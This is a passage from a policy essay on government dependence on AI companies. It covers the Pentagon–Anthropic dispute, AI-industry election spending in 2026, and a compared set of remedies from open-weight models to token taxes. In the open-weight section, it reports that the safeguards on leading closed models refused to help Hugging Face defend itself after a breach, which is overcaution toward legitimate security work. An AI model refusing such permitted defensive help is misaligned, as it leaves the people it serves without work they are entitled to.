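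OpenAI accepted the "all lawful purposes" standard and still obtained tighter limits on surveillance in the days after Anthropic's expulsion. A developer comparing the two cases could reasonably conclude that the Pentagon tolerates limits from a supplier that accepts its authority in principle.

Anthropic had also annoyed the administration long before the contract dispute, so rivals can't tell whether the government punished it for its contract terms or its politics. Their safest course is to avoid giving offence over either. In May 2025, when most technology executives were seeking the administration's favour, Anthropic was lobbying Congress against a ban on state AI laws. That October Sacks accused it of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. It had been the only major AI company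 to publicly support California's safety law SB 53. After the law passed, OpenAI said it could "live with it".

Anthropic seems to think the politics matter. It warned investors of "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" because of its views on safety, according to *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump* (Rahman, 2026) reports that the company also listed action against its employees' visas as a risk. Companies have a legal motive to mention every conceivable risk in a prospectus, so these warnings are not predictions. Axios concluded that Anthropic nevertheless had no plans to change its behaviour, according to Political Wire's *Anthropic Warns of Trump Backlash in IPO Filing* (2026).

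Palantir had to replace Claude in its military software because of a quarrel between its customer and its supplier. That may have encouraged it to use "fine-tuned open-weight models", which it advertised in its third-quarter results. No developer can withdraw such a model once Palantir has a copy. Cost and performance could explain the choice equally well.

### Campaign money in the 2026 midterms

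Leading the Future, a network of super PACs launched in August 2025, is the largest political effort by people in the AI industry. Super PACs may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. The network reported raising $125 million by the end of that year. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife have given $25 million, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave $12.5 million in 2025. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, is also a backer, according to Common Dreams' *Watchdog’s Online Tracker*.

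OpenAI stresses that it is independent of the network, but its head of global policy reportedly helped to conceive it (Los Angeles Times, *'I got crushed'*, 2026). OpenAI and the network both want AI regulated only at the federal level. Meta planned to spend a further $65 million on state elections through two committees of its own (Los Angeles Times, *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates*, 2026).

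On the other side, Public First Action raised $80 million for candidates who favour more oversight, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026). Anthropic's $40 million equalled about five hours of its third-quarter revenue. It was also 40% of the most the company could have earned from the Pentagon in a year, which suggests that the rules matter more to it than the contract did.

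Leading the Future's advertisements were mostly about subjects such as the economy and immigration, not AI. Its best-known target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had supported AI regulation. The network spent more than $8 million against him, and he lost his primary for a seat in Congress in June. His defeat after such heavy spending might frighten other legislators even if the advertisements did not cause it. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the industry, told WIRED that the purpose was intimidation.

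The industry's spending was less successful in the general election. The two largest networks, one on each side, spent $50.7 million on primaries, but only 5% of their direct spending went to contested general election races, according to an analysis by The Intercept that HR NEWS summarises. UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham* reported that two committees that support the industry spent $4.8 million backing Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, who lost. Most of the other candidates Leading the Future supported in competitive races also lost, though dozens of those it supported in safer races won.

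Public First's record was also mixed. Several of the Republicans it backed lost, but its Democrats did better. It gave $3 million to a committee supporting Scott Wiener, the author of California's safety bills, who was leading when the results came in. In exit polls, 56% of voters called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their decision, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. The industry is so unpopular that its support may hurt candidates more than it helps them if voters find out who paid for the advertisements.

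Leading the Future's political spending is weak evidence that government dependence shapes what AI firms do. The group copied its methods from the cryptocurrency industry, which spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2024 elections even though the armed forces did not depend on it. Any rich industry that expects new laws has reason to do the same. Leading the Future did use dependence as part of its argument, since a spokesman said that a single national framework would create American jobs and help to win the race against China.

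In September, before the losses, Brockman dropped a plan to give another $25 million. Leading the Future says it will spend again in the 2028 campaign, and Guardrails Alliance, a group that wants stricter rules, says it will oppose the candidates the industry supports.

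## What would reduce the dependence, and at what cost?

A government depends less on an AI firm if it would lose less when the firm left or could replace the firm sooner. Most remedies help with only one kind of dependence. For example, a reserve fund can cover a treasury's lost revenue when AI share prices fall, but it can't help an army whose targeting software has stopped working.

### More suppliers

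The Pentagon has tried this remedy more seriously than any other. Companies used to need 18 months or longer to get their products onto secret and top-secret networks. Newer suppliers say it now takes less than three months, according to Republic World's *Pentagon Reaches Agreements With Top AI Companies, But Not Anthropic*. The department's January 2026 AI strategy also called for systems that allow "component replacement at commercial velocity", as quoted in Singh's *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point* (2026).

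The three-month figure comes from companies that benefited from the change, and it may not cover every delay. In September, permission to run a product on military networks could still take up to 18 months, though the department was reviewing the process, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley*. Both figures could be right if officials speed up approval for the developers they most want and make the others wait. Nobody has published enough to tell whether officials save time by working faster or by checking less.

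Having several models also protects the Pentagon against a supplier that falls behind its rivals. Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, asked Vincent and other reporters what would have happened if its only model "hadn't kept up with the frontier". But using several models takes more work. Federal News Network's *The Pentagon is rewriting how it buys AI* (2026), a commentary in favour of the change, concedes that integration becomes harder and coordination more complex.

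In the invented figures used earlier, keeping a second supplier ready cut the cost of leaving the first by 55. If the chance of a break with the first supplier is one in five in any year, readiness saves 11 a year on average. The government should be willing to pay somewhat more than 11 a year for it, because a ready alternative also limits what the first supplier can demand while it stays.

Competition between developers reduces each one's leverage over the government, but not the industry's. Developers can still lobby together against a tax or a safety rule, and a shortage of chips would hurt most of them at once. More models may even strengthen Palantir, because the military uses Palantir's Maven platform to connect models to its data.

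Having a second supplier also does not settle what the military may do with AI. When OpenAI took Anthropic's place, Sanders and Schneier (2026) wrote in *Don’t Bet That the Pentagon—or Anthropic—Is Acting in the Public Interest* that the answer was to renovate democratic institutions, not to look for a more ethical company. They are right about surveillance and autonomous weapons, which need public rules no matter who sells the software. But Congress may take years to pass such rules, and a government can find a second supplier in the meantime.

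### The right to keep a system running

A cheaper remedy is to plan for the supplier's departure in the contract. *Silicon Valley can't own the Pentagon's kill switch*, a commentary in the Washington Examiner, argues that the government should be able to stop any AI system a mission depends on, freeze an approved version, return to an earlier one, and continue essential operations if the supplier leaves.

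The Pentagon had something close to this with Claude, since the copies on its classified networks worked without Anthropic's help. Such rights are worth less when the supplier runs the service itself, as with Starlink. A frozen model also gets no fixes and falls further behind newer models every month.

Suppliers will charge for these rights, and a government is in the best position to bargain for them before it signs a contract. Britain's National Health Service could have asked in 2023 to keep the applications that run on Palantir's platform. It would now have to pay to rebuild them if it changed supplier.

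### Open-weight models

A government that uses an open-weight model has the right to a working copy from the start. Under the export restrictions of June 2026, Anthropic cut off every user of Claude Fable 5 because it could not check their nationality in real time, according to @IT's *中国製AIが上位を占有、米国製AIに3倍差* (2026). An agency running an open-weight model on its own machines would have kept its access.

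A government that uses open-weight models has to accept an older level of performance. Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that on 3 December 2026 Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, was 93 days behind the best proprietary models. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. The research group Epoch AI puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months, which it says is similar to the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

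Those figures probably understate the gap for an agency's own work. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, and a ministry's case files are more like the private questions.

Limited hardware widens the gap further. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, the software non-profit Mozilla estimated the gap at 4.4 months in September for models that run in large data centres. But the best open-weight model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top model on a widely used index, and the best that fits on one chip scored 23 points below. Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, needed 64 or more specialised chips in Mozilla's set-up.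 A government without that many chips would have to rent them, probably from one of the cloud companies it already depends on.

For most office work, a six-month delay is tolerable. State Department diplomats kept working with an older OpenAI model after they lost access to Claude. The delay matters more in cyber defence, where an attacker may have the newest model. Even there, open-weight models have an advantage when closed models refuse to help. When hackers broke into the AI company Hugging Face, the safeguards on the leading closed models prevented them from helping with its defence, so the company used GLM, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Zhipu, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*.

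Running a model is also harder than downloading it, because the agency becomes responsible for the machines, security, updates and legal compliance (Business Standard, *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*). In Mozilla's survey, 51% of teams that used open models had got a product into regular use, compared with 63% of teams that used closed ones. The difference was larger in big companies, so money alone does not solve the problem. But heavy users who manage it can save a lot. The payments company Stripe cut the cost of running its models by 73%.

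A government also can't be sure that the next version will be open. Meta has stopped publishing its best models, and Moonshot attached stricter conditions to Kimi K3 than to K2. American agencies face a political obstacle too, because the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. In July the White House suggested that it might ban American companies from using them. If it did, those companies would face Ergo's gap of 177 days instead of Kimi's 93.

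### Public ownership and public experts

Toh and Mullins want the government to rebuild its ability to develop, maintain and oversee the main parts of its AI systems, starting with the data. They admit the government would have to absorb "inefficiencies and upfront costs", but do not estimate them.

The US Army depends on Palantir for its data platform, Vantage. Palantir owns the software, and in December 2024 it announced a contract extension through 2028 worth up to $618 million. If the Army left Palantir, it would be back where it was in 2016, without a decent system of its own, according to The Flaw's *The “Mother Of All Venture Capital”*.

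But a government that builds its own system to avoid depending on a supplier harms its soldiers if the system is bad. When the Army earlier tried to manage without Palantir, it spent years developing its own intelligence system, which many soldiers disliked. In 2016 a federal court ruled that the Army had broken the law by planning a new version without properly considering commercial products.

Palantir's technology chief Shyam Sankar and his co-author Madeline Hart argue against public ownership in a book extract, *A brave Marine colonel took on the Pentagon*. They write that the companies had already invested billions in the products they brought to Maven, so the government was buying finished software, not paying for research. They quote Drew Cukor, the officer who founded Maven, asking why a company would hand over its intellectual property if it could not sell the product afterwards.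 Palantir makes its money by licensing software it owns, but the point is fair for software that existed before the contract. It is much less convincing for connections and workflows that Palantir built with public money for one customer.

The American government could own an AI platform and hire contractors to run it, a compromise it already uses for its nuclear weapons laboratories. When it replaced the University of California as sole operator of Los Alamos in 2006, the buildings, the equipment and most of the staff stayed. Owning the AI platform would likewise let the Pentagon change contractors without rebuilding the system.

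The Pentagon's AI office has started by working to connect 800 data sources for about 3 million users, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Officials Detail Push to Make Data Ready for Mission AI*. It also promotes open technical standards so that parts from different companies fit together. An essay in War on the Rocks supports these standards but warns that they leave suppliers in control of the definitions a platform applies to the data. The government would need its own specialists to write and check those definitions.

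The US government struggles to hire AI engineers. A young AI engineer without a master's degree can earn about $145,000 at a mid-sized technology company but only about $55,000 in government, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI regulation. Paying 200 such engineers the private rate would cost an extra $18 million a year, less than 1% of the $2.3 billion the Pentagon requested for Maven and its companion system in 2027. Senior researchers cost far more, but a department mostly needs people who can test a product and tell when a supplier is wrong. *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026) describes how the Pentagon instead cut its own capacity for testing and risk assessment while it bought more AI.

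### State-backed domestic models

A domestic model protects a country if a foreign government restricts exports. China has come closest to the frontier this way. It supports Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu through a state fund of about $8 billion and other measures, according to @IT, and Moonshot's best model is about three months behind the frontier. State support doesn't explain all of this progress, since DeepSeek grew out of a private hedge fund and Alibaba was already rich.

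In Switzerland, two federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released the language model Apertus in September 2025, publishing its training data and methods as well as its parameters. On general tests it performed about as well as models Meta had published more than a year earlier. Swiss government offices can inspect it completely, but few would choose it for difficult work.

South Korea made companies compete to build a domestic model. In August 2025 the government chose five teams, offered them chips and data, and set a target of 95% of the performance of the leading foreign models. In January 2026 it dropped two of the teams, including Naver, the country's biggest internet company, which had used a component trained by Alibaba. South Korea is rich and has its own chipmakers, but it still found it hard both to define a domestic model and to build one.

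Using a domestic model means that a domestic developer, rather than a foreign one, can withdraw it, but all three countries still rely on some foreign technology. The Swiss trained Apertus on Nvidia chips, and American export controls limit the chips that Chinese developers can buy.

A national champion may also be no easier to regulate than a foreign company. A government can order a domestic company to do more than it can order a foreign one, and China requires developers to register their public chatbots and pass a security review. But a government also wants its champion to succeed. In November 2023, while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for the large models that other products depend on, and proposed codes of conduct instead. France had a promising developer in Mistral, which employed a former French digital minister, Cédric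 O, as an adviser. The final law kept binding rules. Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft in February 2024, less than three months after negotiators agreed on the Act.

Germany and Italy took the same position as France, so Mistral cannot fully explain it. Still, the episode suggests that a government may replace a foreign company's leverage with a domestic company's structural power. Other countries can offset that power, as they did in the European negotiations, but not when a government regulates its national champion on its own.

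### Compulsion and nationalisation

The main American law for compelling suppliers is the Defense Production Act of 1950. It lets the president require companies to accept government orders and fill them before other customers' orders. It also lets the government allocate scarce materials and facilities and finance new production. Congress has to renew most of these powers periodically.

The Act is better suited to securing computing capacity than to resolving a dispute over a model's limits. During a shortage, the government could require a cloud company to serve the military first. But the Commerce Department's rules let a company reject an order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who will not meet its regular terms of sale. Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was one of those terms, and that a model retrained to drop its limits was a new product. Hegseth threatened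 in February 2026 to use the Act but did not, so no court had to decide.

Compulsion gives the government access in an emergency, when it can't wait for a better contract. But the government still needs the company's engineers, who can do the minimum or resign. A commentary from the University of Oxford notes that the Pentagon had milder options in its dispute with Anthropic, such as ending the contract or inviting new bids, and warns of a chilling effect on other companies. DefenseScoop (2026) published a similar warning from a former Pentagon innovation official. Large firms have not been deterred, and seven of them signed up for the classified networks within about nine weeks. However, that count can't show whether any start-ups decided never to approach the Pentagon.

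Nationalisation goes further, because the government would own the company. The president can't do this alone. When Harry Truman seized the steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to. Congress can authorise a takeover, as it did for the railways, which the government ran from 1917 to 1920, but the Constitution requires fair compensation. If Anthropic is worth the $2 trillion it was aiming for when it listed its shares, buying it would cost nearly 40% of a year's federal revenue.

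The case for public ownership is that voters, not shareholders, should control a technology that could decide wars, and that the public should receive the profits. A government that owned all the competing developers could also slow development without losing customers to a rival. The case against is that the state would become developer, customer and regulator at once. Anthropic refused to support mass surveillance, but under public ownership nobody outside the government could do the same. If a state that earns its money from AI also needs its citizens less, nationalisation would make that problem worse. Researchers could also move abroad, leaving the government with models that soon became outdated.

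### Saving the windfall

A reserve fund gives a treasury time to adjust when AI firms' payments fall, though it does not make the treasury less reliant on those firms. In November 2026 California's voters approved Proposition 2, which lets the state save up to 20% of its general tax revenue, up from 10%, and requires it to save more during booms. The state must put $9 billion into its reserves this year, according to CalMatters.

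One year's deposit under the rule would cover about three months of the $35 billion annual deficit that California's budget analysts expect after a crash, so covering a full year's deficit would take roughly four years of deposits. The rule would have helped more if voters had passed it at the start of the boom.

Saving would also leave less money for current services. Cuts to health care for undocumented immigrants take effect next year unless the new governor, Xavier Becerra, finds money to prevent them. The same voters passed Proposition 3, which made a temporary income tax on top earners permanent. The tax brings in money but keeps California reliant on people whose incomes follow the stock market. Gabe Petek, who heads the Legislative Analyst's Office, says that to close the gap without borrowing, the state would have to reverse nearly all the expansions of public services since 2019–20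 or find an even larger tax.

A sovereign wealth fund is meant to last longer. Norway puts its oil income into one and aims to spend only the expected return, about 3% a year, so a fall in the oil price has little immediate effect on public services. At that rate, California's $9 billion would provide $270 million a year. Such a fund can replace the revenue from a lost industry only after decades of saving. Alaska puts at least a quarter of its mineral royalties into a fund that has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. The dividend gives residents a personal reason to watch what politicians do with the fund.

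Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would start a public fund with a one-time tax on large AI companies, paid in shares, and Senator Mark Kelly's plan would use contributions from technology firms to support workers and infrastructure (Faivre and Cen, *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). A fund that kept the AI shares would lose value when tax revenue fell. It would also give the government a financial interest in particular companies, as it already has in Intel. Selling the shares gradually and buying a wide range of foreign assets would reduce both problems.

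### Taxing tokens

Irwin and colleagues propose a tax on AI use that adds a percentage to the price of the tokens a model reads and writes. If a customer's tokens cost $1 and the rate is 10%, the developer pays the government 10 cents. The tax would apply only to sales to final consumers, to avoid discouraging business investment, and only to companies above a certain revenue, to avoid burdening small developers.

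Developers would have a reason to report too few tokens, so the cloud company that runs the model would check the count in up to three stages:

1. It compares the developer's figures with its own records, without looking inside the model.
2. If that fails, it charges a standard amount based on the average use of that type of model. Norway taxes oil in a similar way, with official prices that companies cannot manipulate.
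3. As a last resort, the developer has to open the model's workings to an outside auditor.

Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that the first two stages are unsolved research problems, so for now every audit would need the third. Google would also have a conflict of interest, because it sells both cloud computing and models and would be checking itself. And a treasury that relied on three cloud companies to measure its tax would become dependent on them.

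The tax would be charged where the customer is, so a developer could not avoid it by moving its servers, and countries without their own developers could collect it too. This partly answers the most common objection to AI taxes. But Faivre and Cen note that a tax on tokens misses the training of models, which companies can move to places with lower taxes. It could also encourage large customers to run their own models, leaving no seller to count the tokens. Irwin and colleagues suggest tracking advanced chips to find such users, which would require far more surveillance of business than an ordinary sales tax. They also expect the United States to threaten tariffs, as it did over European taxes on digital services, and recommend that countries act together.

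Faivre and Cen also warn of regulatory capture, in which AI firms could win exemptions or definitions that move the burden to smaller companies and consumers. This is a realistic worry because research links corporate lobbying to lower effective tax rates. A simple tax with few exemptions would give firms less to lobby for, but the proposed token tax has different rates for different models and languages, a revenue threshold, and an exemption for business use.

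The business exemption also weakens the tax's main purpose, which is to make up for lost taxes on wages. An insurer that replaced its clerks with AI would pay no tax on the tokens. For now, the tax would raise little. If all of OpenAI's revenue of about $50 billion a year were taxable in the United States, a 10% rate would raise $5 billion, about 0.1% of federal revenue. Falling prices would reduce the yield further. Mozilla found that the price of running a model about as good as GPT-4 fell from $20 to $0.40 per million tokens in three years. A 10% tax would have fallen from $2 to $0.04, so use would have had to grow 50-fold to keep the revenue steady.

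A small levy could still pay for public expertise. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests advanced models, was due to receive up to $10 million in the 2026 budget year. A levy of 0.1% on OpenAI's revenue alone would raise five times as much. Faivre and Cen compare such a levy with the fees tobacco companies pay for their own regulation. Congress would need to guarantee a minimum budget, or the centre's staff would have a reason to want the industry's sales to grow.

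### The remedies compared

| Remedy | What it reduces | Main cost | What it leaves or makes worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several suppliers | Any one developer's leverage | Extra integration and certification | Reliance on shared chips, clouds and Palantir's platform |
| Right to keep a system running | Harm from a sudden departure | A higher contract price | The frozen system ages |
| Open-weight models | A developer's power to withdraw its model | About three to six months of performance, plus staff and hardware | Reliance on chips and on future releases |
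| Public data, platforms and experts | Lock-in to a platform | Higher pay, upfront investment and the risk of a poor product | Reliance on commercial models |
| State-backed domestic models | Exposure to foreign governments | Subsidies, and often weaker models | A champion the state may not want to regulate |
| Compulsion | Refusal in an emergency | Lawsuits and less willing suppliers | Reliance on the firm's engineers |
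| Nationalisation | Private control of the technology | Compensation on the scale of the federal budget | The state supervises itself |
| Reserve fund | Sudden cuts after a fall in revenue | Less spending or more debt today | Reliance on the same taxpayers |
| Sovereign wealth fund | Reliance on current AI revenue, over decades | Decades of saving | A conflict of interest if it holds AI shares |
| Token tax | Reliance on taxing wages, profits and share prices | Difficult audits and possible US tariffs | Greater reliance on AI as a source of revenue |
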